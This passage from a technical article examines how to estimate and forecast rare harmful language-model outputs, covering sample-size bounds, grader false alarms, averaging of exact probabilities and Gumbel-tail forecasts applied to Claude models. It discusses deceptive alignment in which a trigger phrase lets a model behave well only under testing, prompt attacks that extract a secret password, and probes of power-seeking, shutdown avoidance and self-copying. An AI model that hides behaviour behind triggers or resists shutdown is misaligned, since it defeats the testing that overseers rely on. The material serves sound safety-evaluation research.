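That bound is for detecting a behaviour. For measuring its frequency, Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross proved a general result in 2000, which Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008) restate in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*. Take any method that decides for itself when to stop sampling and that lands within a relative error of ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For outcomes between 0 and 1 with mean μ and variance σ², the number of draws must be at least a constant times

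max(σ², εμ) / (ε²μ²) · log(2/δ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, σ² is μ(1 − μ), which cancels one factor of μ, so for small μ the bound is about log(2/δ)/(ε²μ). The same four researchers found an algorithm that meets the bound up to a constant factor, so any further improvement can be at most a constant factor.

They also removed the need to know μ, which the table above requires, by fixing the number of hits in advance instead of the number of draws. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, their simplest rule keeps sampling until it has 1,167 hits. *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin* (Huber, 2013) reduced this to 388 hits, or an average of 388/μ draws. Its method adds a random waiting time to each draw, which makes the distribution of the relative error independent of μ. With μ = 0.01 known in advance, the smallest sufficient sample would be about 375/μ, so not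 knowing μ adds only a few per cent to the average number of draws. Huber also proved that any method with this accuracy needs at least about 84/μ draws on average. If μ is zero, such a rule never stops, and a tester who runs out of money has to use the rule of three instead.

The tester may be able to avoid the limits in these proofs by choosing prompts deliberately instead of drawing them from D, or by looking inside the model, where A and B must differ somewhere. The tester can also assume something that rules B out. Such an assumption can enormously reduce the number of samples needed, but those samples can't confirm the assumption. Butler and Finelli discuss an example from aviation, in which several teams write separate versions of a program so that the others can outvote one version's errors. If each of two versions fails once in 10⁵ hours and the failures are independent, both fail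 in the same hour about once in 10¹⁰ hours, and engineers can establish this with a feasible amount of testing. But if the true rate of joint failures were one in 10⁷ hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely still show none. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

### Wu and Hilton's sample sizes

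To test estimation methods on rare tokens, Wu and Hilton needed the true probabilities for comparison. They measured these by direct sampling, with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) draws for each combination of model and input distribution. This was feasible because their models were tiny and their prompts short. One set of draws also covers every token in the vocabulary, since each run of the model produces a hit for some token. They then picked tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and limited each estimation method to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls.

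| True probability | Expected hits in 2¹⁶ draws | Chance of at least one hit in 2¹⁶ draws | Expected hits in 2³² draws | Relative standard error with 2³² draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 48% | 42,950 | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 | 6.3% | 4,295 | 1.5% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0066 | 0.7% | 429 | 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00066 | 0.07% | 43 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000066 | 0.007% | 4.3 | 48% |

The "ground truth" is excellent for the more common tokens and rough for the rarest. A token with a true probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear 4.3 times in 2³² draws, with a relative standard error of 48%. A token had to appear at least five times to enter the test set, because four hits give a measured probability just under 10⁻⁹. This cut-off introduces a small bias, since it includes some tokens whose true probability is slightly too low but which were drawn more often than expected, and excludes some just above the line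 that were drawn less often. The exact 95% interval for five hits runs from 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, a sevenfold range, so for the rarest tokens the data can't distinguish a perfect estimate from one that is off by a third. This hardly affects comparisons between methods whose errors span several orders of magnitude, but it would matter for judging a highly accurate method.

Wu and Hilton chose the smaller budget so that direct sampling "would almost never result in any positive estimates" in the range they tested. This holds for most of the range, but a token at the top, with a probability of 10⁻⁵, appears in nearly half of all samples of that size. If the tokens were spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, about 6% of them would appear at least once.

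A single hit in 65,536 draws gives an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, whatever the token's true probability. That is 53% too high if the true probability is 10⁻⁵, about 15 times too high if it is 10⁻⁶, and about 15,000 times too high if it is 10⁻⁹. Direct sampling is correct on average only because these overestimates are rare enough to be balanced by the runs with no hits, which give an estimate of zero.

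### When false alarms outnumber the failures

Wu and Hilton's target behaviour is easy to check, because the output either is the chosen token or isn't. When a second model has to judge the outputs, its mistakes put a floor under what direct sampling can measure. Let s be the share of real failures that the grader flags, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The rate of flags is then

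q = sμ + f(1 − μ)

When μ is much smaller than f, the first term is negligible and q is approximately the grader's false-alarm rate. For example, the hypothetical grader from the previous section flags 90% of harmful outputs and one in 10,000 harmless outputs.

| True rate μ | Rate of flags q | Overestimate (q/μ) | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.00100 | 1.0 times | 90% |
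| 10⁻⁵ | 0.000109 | 11 times | 8% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.000100 | 1,000 times | 0.09% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000100 | 100,000 times | 0.0009% |

In the first row, the false alarms happen to almost exactly offset the failures the grader misses. From the second row down, the flag rate barely changes while the true rate falls by a factor of 10,000. Taking more samples only makes the estimate of f more precise. The rule of three also stops being useful, because three million harmless outputs would still produce about 300 flags, so a run with no flags is extremely unlikely.

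If the tester knew f and s exactly, subtraction would recover the true rate as μ = (q − f)/(s − f). But this takes many draws, because q − f is a small difference between two much larger numbers. Most of the random variation in the number of flags comes from false alarms, and a relative standard error of ε takes about f/(s²ε²μ²) draws, which grows as 1/μ². For μ = 10⁻⁶ and an error of 10%, this grader would need about 12 billion draws, while a perfect one would need 100 million. The tester would also have to know f to within about one part in a thousand, which would take a calibration set of billions of outputs known to be harmless.

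Having people check the flagged outputs takes much less work. To collect 100 confirmed failures at μ = 10⁻⁶, the tester would run the model about 110 million times and send roughly 11,000 flagged outputs to reviewers, which is a big job but feasible. Review brings the number of runs back down to the ordinary 1/μ scaling, as long as the reviewers almost never mark an acceptable output as a failure. The estimate would still be 10% too low, because nobody checks the failures that the grader missed.

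Another option is to define the behaviour more strictly. Wu and Hilton suggest this for tests that look for catastrophic behaviour over a very broad range of prompts. They write that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be so demanding that a model could not meet it "by accident", to prevent false positives.

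## Why averaging exact probabilities over sampled prompts may not help

When the output is a fixed string, counting hits wastes information. A prompt with π(y|x) = 10⁻⁴ and a prompt with π(y|x) = 10⁻¹² will both almost always count as misses, yet a forward pass over each would show that the first is a hundred million times more likely to produce y. So instead of waiting for y to appear, the tester could draw n prompts from D, compute π(y|x) exactly for each one, and take the average:

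μ̂ = (1/n) · Σ_i π(y|x_i)

Like the share of hits, this estimate is correct on average, and it is never zero if the system samples from the full softmax. How much it helps depends on how evenly π(y|x) is spread over the prompts, and for some behaviours it doesn't help at all.

Statisticians call this method Rao–Blackwellization or conditional Monte Carlo. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits the underlying theorem to C. R. Rao and David Blackwell, who proved it independently in 1945 and 1947. The theorem implies that replacing a random outcome with its expected value, given part of the information behind it, doesn't change the mean and can't increase the variance. Here, the outcome is whether y appears (1 or 0), the information is the prompt x, and the expected value is π(y|x).

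### The variance between prompts

Write π for π(y|x), with x drawn from D. By the law of total variance, the variance of a single hit-or-miss draw is

μ(1 − μ) = Var(π) + E[π(1 − π)]

Computing π exactly removes E[π(1 − π)], the variance from sampling outputs, but leaves Var(π), the variance between prompts. In the toy table of five prompts, this cuts the total variance from 0.0394 to 0.0121, so the tester needs about 3.3 times fewer prompts for the same accuracy.

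*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using exact probabilities for multiple-choice tests in which the model's first token is its answer. If the chance of a correct answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance from sampling answers is 1/6, so exact probabilities remove two thirds of the total. Sampling several answers per question and averaging them approaches the same limit. Two answers remove a third of the variance, and six remove five ninths. Wang found that when two models answer the same benchmark questions, the noise from sampling answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. But such comparisons cancel out much of the variation in question difficulty, so they are a poor guide to rare outputs.

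Sampling several replies per prompt makes sense for a benchmark with a limited number of questions, but it is less useful when new prompts are freely available. With K sampled replies to each of n prompts, the variance of the estimate is (Var(π) + E[π(1 − π)]/K)/n, where π is a prompt's elicitation probability. For a fixed total of B = nK replies, this equals (K · Var(π) + E[π(1 − π)])/B, which is smallest at K = 1. If every reply takes the same compute, the tester gets the most precise estimate by using a new prompt for each one. This matters for behaviours that can be worded in countless ways, because no single forward pass gives their elicitation probability.

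For a fixed string, the exact method has a standard error of √(Var(π)/n). Setting this equal to εμ, for a relative standard error of ε, gives

n = Var(π) / (μ²ε²)

Since π is at most 1, π² is at most π, so Var(π) = E[π²] − μ² can't exceed μ(1 − μ). Averaging exact probabilities therefore never requires more prompts than counting occurrences of y. For a rare output, the ratio of the sample size for averaging to that for counting is approximately E[π²]/μ − μ. The first term is the average of π over prompts, weighted by how often each prompt produces y. It is approximately the average of π(y|x) over the prompts behind every occurrence of y in a very long deployment. If those prompts typically gave y a one-in-10,000 chance, exact probabilities reduce the sample size about 10,000-fold, but if they made y almost certain, the sample size barely falls.

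The guarantee against higher variance applies only when the exact expectation replaces the whole outcome. Replacing the parts of a sum one at a time can increase the variance, because the random parts may have been cancelling each other out. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) averages token by token to measure how far one model's output distribution differs from another's, and states that this can never increase the variance. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two-token strings. The plain estimate is always 0.69, the correct value, while the token-by-token estimate is 0.14 half the time and 1.24 the other half. In the second paper's experiments with real models, the plain estimate had the lower variance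 on 1.5% of 4,096 prompts.

### Three models with the same target probability

Three hypothetical models each have an average probability μ = 10⁻⁹ of producing the output y across prompts. In the even model, every prompt gives y a probability of 10⁻⁹. In the patchy model, one prompt in 10⁵ gives y a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the rest give it almost none. In the triggered model, one prompt in 10⁹ gives y a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0.

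| Model | Var(π) | Prompts for a 10% relative standard error, exact probabilities | Draws for the same error, counting hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 1 | 10¹¹ |
| Patchy | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁷ | 10¹¹ |
| Triggered | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |

A tester who only counts hits can't tell these models apart, because each draw is equally likely to be a hit in all three. With exact probabilities, a single forward pass on the even model gives the right answer.

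For the patchy model, Var(π) is 10⁻⁵ × (10⁻⁴)² − (10⁻⁹)², or about 10⁻¹³. Dividing by μ²ε² = 10⁻¹⁸ × 0.01 gives 10⁷ prompts, which take under three hours at 1,000 passes per second, compared with more than three years for counting occurrences of y. The tester is in effect counting risky prompts, which are 10,000 times more common than occurrences of y. A 10% relative standard error takes about 100 hits, and ten million prompts contain about 100 risky ones. The 1/μ law still applies, but with the frequency of risky prompts in place of μ.

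For the triggered model, π(y|x) is either 0 or 1 on each prompt, so computing it exactly gives no more information than sampling a single reply.

### False precision

The formula for n requires Var(π), which the tester has to estimate from the same sample. If the sample contains no risky prompts, the estimate of Var(π) will be far too small, and so will the error bar.

Suppose the ordinary prompts in the patchy model each give y a probability of about 10⁻¹². This raises the true μ only slightly, to 1.001 × 10⁻⁹. The probability that a sample of 1,000 prompts contains no risky prompt is (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. In that case, the average is about 10⁻¹², a thousand times too low. If π varies among the ordinary prompts with a standard deviation as large as its mean, the tester will report a relative standard error of about 3%, even though the true value is some 30,000 standard errors away.

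In nearly all of the remaining 1% of samples, one risky prompt raises the average to 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too high. The overestimates and underestimates balance, so the method is still correct on average, but no sample of 1,000 prompts can give an estimate near 10⁻⁹. Checking whether the average has settled doesn't help much either, because on a typical run it would stay flat for tens of thousands of prompts and then jump by a factor of a thousand or more when the first risky prompt arrived.

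Counting hits is less likely to mislead here. Zero hits in 1,000 draws gives an upper bound of 0.3% by the rule of three, so the test was clearly too small to measure anything rarer. Without further assumptions, the exact probabilities support almost the same bound, even though they look like measurements of something much rarer. Let M be the largest π(y|x) in the sample. With 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of all prompts have a higher value than M. Each of those prompts could have π(y|x) = 1, so the upper bound on μ is M + 3/n. If the tester somehow knew that no prompt could exceed a ceiling c, the bound would improve to M + 3c/n. With c = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 prompts, the 3c/n term is 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is still 300 times the true value.

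In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) classes sample averages as inductive estimates because they depend on the assumption that the remaining inputs behave like the sampled ones. He writes that testing a model on n random inputs reveals almost nothing about behaviours much rarer than 1/n. That is too pessimistic for the even model, where one prompt is enough to measure a probability of 10⁻⁹. But the tester would have to know that the model is even, and nearly identical probabilities on 1,000 sampled prompts wouldn't establish that, because the patchy model usually produces them too.

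Differences as large as those in the patchy model also occur in practice. In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful reply to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5 × 10⁻¹². For the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³. If users chose the 26 wordings equally often, the average probability would be at least 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten million times the estimate for the original wording.

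The lower number may itself be falsely precise. Angell and colleagues estimated it from a limited number of replies by a modified version of the model, and if those replies missed the most likely kinds of harmful answer, the estimate would be too low. Direct sampling broadly confirmed their high estimates for the riskiest rewordings, but a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² is too small to check that way.

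### Argmax decoding

Under argmax decoding, π(y|x) is always 0 or 1, so averaging the exact probabilities is the same as counting hits. Since π² = π for both values, E[π²] equals μ and Var(π) equals μ(1 − μ), the same as the variance of counting. Wu and Hilton used argmax decoding, so exact string probabilities would not have reduced the billions of draws they needed.

A tester could average the softmax probabilities instead, but as the toy table showed, that average is how often y appears when the model samples its output. If y is a single token, the softmax average in the patchy model is 10⁻⁹, but argmax decoding would practically never produce y, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁴ is hardly ever the most likely one.

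Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise in test scores, because this can turn sampling noise into variance between questions. In a true/false test where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, temperature 0 rounds each chance to 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance from grading one sampled answer per question at the original temperature. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, temperature 0 raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 and increases the variance between questions about fivefold.

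Top-k and top-p cut-offs can have a similar effect, because they set π(y|x) to zero on many prompts, leaving fewer prompts to contribute the remaining probability. If y is a single token, a top-p value of 0.99 would normally remove it from the outputs of the even and patchy models and leave the triggered model unchanged.

### Spread-out and concentrated behaviours

The best evidence that exact probabilities can help comes from ordinary phrases. Re and colleagues took 7,647 phrases of one to six words from English texts and estimated how often each occurs in text generated by GPT-2. They generated 4,000 texts and computed the probability, at every position, that the phrase would come next given the preceding text, which serves as the prompt in the formulas above. For phrases with a frequency between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, averaging these probabilities typically took 0.15% as much computation as counting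 to reach the same variance, including the extra passes. The figure was 2.8% for frequencies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and 71% for the most common phrases.

Averaging exact probabilities helps most with rare phrases, because they usually appear where they had only a small probability. Even so, their probability varies widely between positions, so ordinary phrases are more like the patchy model than the even one. In the even model, a phrase is equally likely everywhere, so the variance is zero and a single position is enough.

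These figures cover only the 2,831 phrases common enough for a reliable comparison. For phrases of seven or more tokens, Re and colleagues found no occurrences in four million generated texts, while the exact method produced an estimate for every one, so there are no counts to check those estimates against. If such a phrase occurs mostly in an unusual context missing from the 4,000 texts, its estimate will be too low, and its error bar may not show this.

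Exact probabilities also reduce variance less when more of the randomness comes before the step where they are used. When Re and colleagues averaged only over the last token needed to complete a target, the variance typically fell by less than 1%, because the earlier tokens still had to appear by chance. They also applied their method to the readability experiment by Dorman and colleagues, where the score depends on the whole text. Averaging over the final token reduced the variance of the original estimator by 8%, and the best of their learned predictors reduced it by 13%. Miller recommends next-token probabilities only for tests without chain-of-thought reasoning, because a sampled reasoning trace effectively becomes part of the prompt and the variance between traces remains.

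Some habits occur mostly in one context but are not hard to find. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI traced the habit partly to the training of a "Nerdy" personality that users could select in ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a response in the Nerdy setting therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

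A sample of prompts could easily handle this much concentration. Concentration is a problem for sampling when the risky contexts are rare, but the Nerdy setting makes up 2.5% of traffic, which is not rare. If the rate were constant within each setting, Var(π) would be about 17μ², and about 1,700 prompts, including about 42 with the Nerdy setting, would give a relative standard error of 10%, however small μ was. The number of prompts needed would be higher in practice, because the rate surely also varies by topic. A test set that left out the setting entirely would give an estimate of only about a third of the true rate, no matter how many prompts it contained.

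How concentrated the risk of harmful replies is seems to depend on how broad the distribution of prompts is. Jones and colleagues used prompts that all asked for instructions for making dangerous substances, and found that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt had a high elicitation probability. Within such a narrow set, the risk can be fairly spread out. Across all the prompts that users send, it is probably much more concentrated. Angell and colleagues tested leading questions because, they say, a typical "safe" prompt has a negligible probability of producing a sycophantic or hallucinated answer. They did not measure this, and they leave it to future work to build a realistic distribution of safe prompts and estimate the frequencies over it.

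When a behaviour depends on a trigger phrase, π(y|x) may be close to 1 on prompts with the phrase and negligible on all others. Wu and Hilton discuss a related case, deceptive alignment, in which a model uses clues to distinguish training from deployment and behaves well only in training. They suggest using an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to every prompt the model could meet in deployment. μ is then positive if the model would ever misbehave, but the relevant prompts become extremely rare. With a vocabulary of 48,262 equally likely tokens, even a three-token trigger would appear at a given position in only about one prompt in 10¹⁴. Exact probabilities would help if near matches to the trigger also raised π(y|x) noticeably, but a model that has learned to recognize the trigger precisely may show no such increase.

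## Forecasting from the riskiest prompts in a small sample

Averaging exact probabilities over a sample of prompts gives a badly wrong estimate when the sample misses the prompts that contribute most to the true average. The riskiest prompts in the sample may still show how fast the risk grows as more prompts arrive. Suppose about one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. A test with one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find no harmful replies, but the trend suggests that they would appear at 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, turned this idea into a forecasting method in February 2025.

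### Quantiles of the elicitation probability

The method needs the elicitation probability of every sampled prompt, and these probabilities vary widely. Angell and colleagues estimated that the question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ chance of getting a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B and a 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ chance from Qwen2.5-7B. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimates were 0.28 and 0.45, respectively. In their test of 313 harmful requests, 73% never got a harmful reply from Phi-4 in 10,000 tries.

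Write p(x) for the elicitation probability of prompt x. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the level that a fraction 1/n of prompts reach:

Pr_{x∼D}[p(x) ≥ Q(n)] = 1/n

So Q(1,000) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in a thousand meets or exceeds. A sample of m prompts gives a rough value of Q(n) for n up to about m, and the method extrapolates to larger n. All three of their risk measures follow from Q:

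- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment prompts. The forecast is Q(n), although the true maximum is random and has a 37% chance of falling below Q(n).
- **Behaviour frequency**, the share of prompts above a threshold τ, is 1/n′, where Q(n′) = τ.
- **Aggregate risk**, the chance of at least one bad reply to n prompts, comes from a simulation. Jones and colleagues draw n elicitation probabilities, using the observed ones for ordinary prompts and the extrapolated ones for prompts rarer than one in m.

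### The Gumbel-tail fit

Elicitation probabilities are awkward to extrapolate directly, because they span many orders of magnitude and can't exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each one to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, p = 10⁻⁶ gives ψ = −2.63, p = 0.001 gives −1.93 and p = 0.5 gives 0.37. The score ψ can be any real number, so any forecast of it converts back to a valid probability.

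They then assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail. According to extreme value theory, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, tends under fairly general conditions to one of three families of distributions, and the Gumbel is one of them. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. The method treats its logarithm as a straight line for high scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

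The slope a is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. By definition, S equals 1/n at the score that one prompt in n reaches. Calling that score Q_ψ(n), we get

log(1/n) = a · Q_ψ(n) + b

−log n − b = a · Q_ψ(n)

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper's formula has log n − b where this derivation gives log n + b, and the minus sign is apparently a misprint. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the plus sign. We convert the score back to a probability with Q(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))).

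Suppose that in the example from the start of this section, the highest elicitation probability in a sample of 1,000 prompts is 0.001, the tenth-highest is 10⁻⁶, and the other eight lie on the line between them. Roughly one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability at least as high as the tenth-highest. The line then has a = −3.32 and b = −13.33.

| n | Score Q_ψ(n) | Probability Q(n) | Source |
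|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | sample |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | sample |
| 10,000 | −1.24 | 0.03 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.55 | 0.18 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.42 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in n adds 0.69 to the score, which halves −log p. In general, −log Q(n) is proportional to n^(1/a), the power law that Jones and colleagues describe. The formula with its sign as printed would give Q(1,000) = 0.998 for a sample whose highest probability was 0.001.

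The line reaches a probability of 0.5 at about n = 2.1 million, so the forecast behaviour frequency for τ = 0.5 is one prompt in 2.1 million. Averaging Q over the whole tail gives μ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which means a 77% chance of at least one bad reply in 100,000 replies. About 95% of that average comes from extrapolating the line beyond the sample.

### Tests on Claude models

The behaviour studied in the main experiment was giving instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the information. Jones and colleagues discarded prompts that already contained a key word of the answer. For each remaining prompt, they computed the probability that the model under test would reply with a fixed harmful sentence, which takes one forward pass.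 They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, with evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000.

The comparison baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, which assumes that −log p is log-normal. The many low-risk prompts therefore largely determine its forecasts for the few high-risk ones. The errors in the table are average absolute differences between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so an error of 1 corresponds to a forecast that is off by a factor of ten.

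| Behaviour | Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed harmful sentence | worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Key word within that sentence | behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Fixed harmful sentence | aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned multiple-choice answer | worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned multiple-choice answer | behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

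The Gumbel-tail method has the smaller error in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, they report that 86% were within a factor of ten.

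A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. Its advantage over the baseline also grew with the size of the evaluation set. With 100 prompts, the average error was 2.0 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the baseline. With 1,000 prompts, the errors were 1.3 and 2.3.

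The baseline does worst on behaviour frequency because a modest error in the height of the tail becomes a large error in how often prompts cross a threshold. For this test, Jones and colleagues used the probability of a single key word, given the part of the sentence before it, because the full sentence was too improbable to cross thresholds of 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging the logarithms of forecasts from many random evaluation sets cut the Gumbel-tail error from 0.8 to 0.4. Much of the error therefore came from chance differences between evaluation sets.

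The probability of one fixed sentence leaves out every other wording of the same instructions, so Jones and colleagues also sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. They sampled 100 replies per prompt, and in some cases 500. They used 10,000 prompts per setting and kept only substances for which no prompt in a preliminary sample had reached a probability of 0.5. The average log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an average log error of 0.47.

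Those errors are far smaller than the 1.7 for the fixed sentence, but the task was easier. The probabilities were large enough to measure with a few hundred replies, which leaves less room for errors of several orders of magnitude. The deployments also had at most 10,000 prompts. When the maximum rose from below 0.5 in evaluation to above 0.5 in deployment, the method predicted the rise 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues don't report how often it predicted such a rise when none occurred.

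Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues criticize the fixed sentence as a handcrafted proxy and offer a way to estimate the probability of any harmful reply with less compute. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% as the evaluation set and the rest as the deployment set, and used their estimates to predict the worst cases among the unseen deployment prompts. The predictions were close, but the test was mild because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set and the random split put rewordings of the same question in both.

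**Misaligned actions.** The prompts were 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Much of that advantage came from questions where a forecast was hardly needed, because some system prompt in the evaluation set already made the bad option the more likely one. On the other questions, the error was 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. The two methods were about equally accurate for averages and other summaries over sets of ten questions.

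Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap model that could write many attack prompts and an expensive one that could write fewer. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Noise in a line through ten points

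Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the ten highest scores in a sample scatter around it, and extrapolation magnifies the scatter. Schwarzer and Niekum derived the resulting error, which depends mainly on the number of fitted points and the ratio of deployment size to evaluation set size. For ten points and a deployment about 20 times as large as the evaluation set, the root-mean-square error is about 3.2 divided by the steepness of the line, or 0.97 in the score for the example above. If the true worst-case probability were 0.06, an error of that size would give a forecast of 0.0006 or 0.35, depending on its direction.

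The method's forecasts are also biased upwards. The highest score in a sample tends to be rarer than the method assumes, and fitting log S to the scores, instead of the scores to log S, makes the extrapolated scores rise too fast. On an ideal tail, the average forecast for a deployment 100 times as large as the evaluation set equals the expected worst case for a deployment 4.6 times that size. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, where only 34% of forecasts were too low and the overestimates in the attack-prompt experiment grew with the length of the extrapolation. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias, but no method that uses only the ten highest scores could reduce the mean squared error by much more than half.

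Ten points are also far too few to check whether the tail is of the Gumbel type. Zhou (2026) estimated the tail shapes of toxicity scores in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. With the 100 highest scores from 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change the shape parameter by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570 extreme scores per model.

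The Gumbel-tail method assumes the tail's shape instead of estimating it. Jones and colleagues justify this assumption by analogy to the power laws that relate a model's loss on text kept out of its training to the amount of training. The analogy is suggestive at best. Zhou's data lend the assumption some support. After a logit transformation, the toxicity tails of four models were close to the Gumbel shape, although two fell off slightly faster. But Zhou scored one reply per prompt for toxicity, so these were tails of toxicity scores, not of elicitation probabilities.

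### When the tail bends or breaks

A Gumbel-type tail is not always straight on the plot. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the normal distribution also belongs to the Gumbel family, but its log S keeps curving downwards. A fitted line will give forecasts that are too high if the tail falls off faster and faster, and too low if the tail flattens out.

The forecast fails more badly when dangerous prompts form a separate cluster. Suppose a model's ten highest probabilities in a sample of 1,000 prompts lie on a straight line from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸. The forecast for a million prompts is then 8 × 10⁻⁵. But suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave every time. A million prompts will contain about ten such prompts, so the true worst-query risk is 1, more than 12,000 times the forecast. Yet 99% of samples of 1,000 prompts contain no trigger and give the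 same line as before, so fitting the line more carefully would not help.

Schwarzer and Niekum built a test of this kind. They told a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to keep a password secret, then attacked it with fairly weak prompts plus a few that an optimizer had tuned to extract it. The tuned prompts made up 0.32% of all prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecasts were too low, as the researchers intended. They chose this task because repeating the original experiment on dangerous substances would have meant releasing hazardous material.

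The same failure appeared without planted prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and computed the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open-weight models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the true maximum, the maximum was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger.

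These figures probably overstate the errors a careful developer would see. The evaluation sets had only 44 prompts, less than half the size of the smallest set Jones and colleagues used, and picking each model's worst deployment size exaggerates the typical error. With larger samples from WildChat, the average forecast for a similar offensive-word score on Qwen3-0.6B was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts by always adding the same safety margin.

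Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation sets may be too small to capture the extreme tail and that their forecasts lack uncertainty estimates. They expect the method to work for much larger deployments, but the deployments they tested were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line by six orders of magnitude, while the ten points that determine it span only one. They also drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same distribution, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) cautions that past traffic may not match what a more capable model receives.

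Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model, rather than changing the forecasting method, so that its riskiest prompts fall closer to the line. In the password test, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords not used in training and made leaks far less likely. Their first attempts on the WildChat prompts ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version cut the squared error about threefold and left the model answering normally. However, the training data in the password test included the rare, tuned prompts, and a developer can't include a trigger that they haven't found.

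## Searching for the rare prompts and reweighting them

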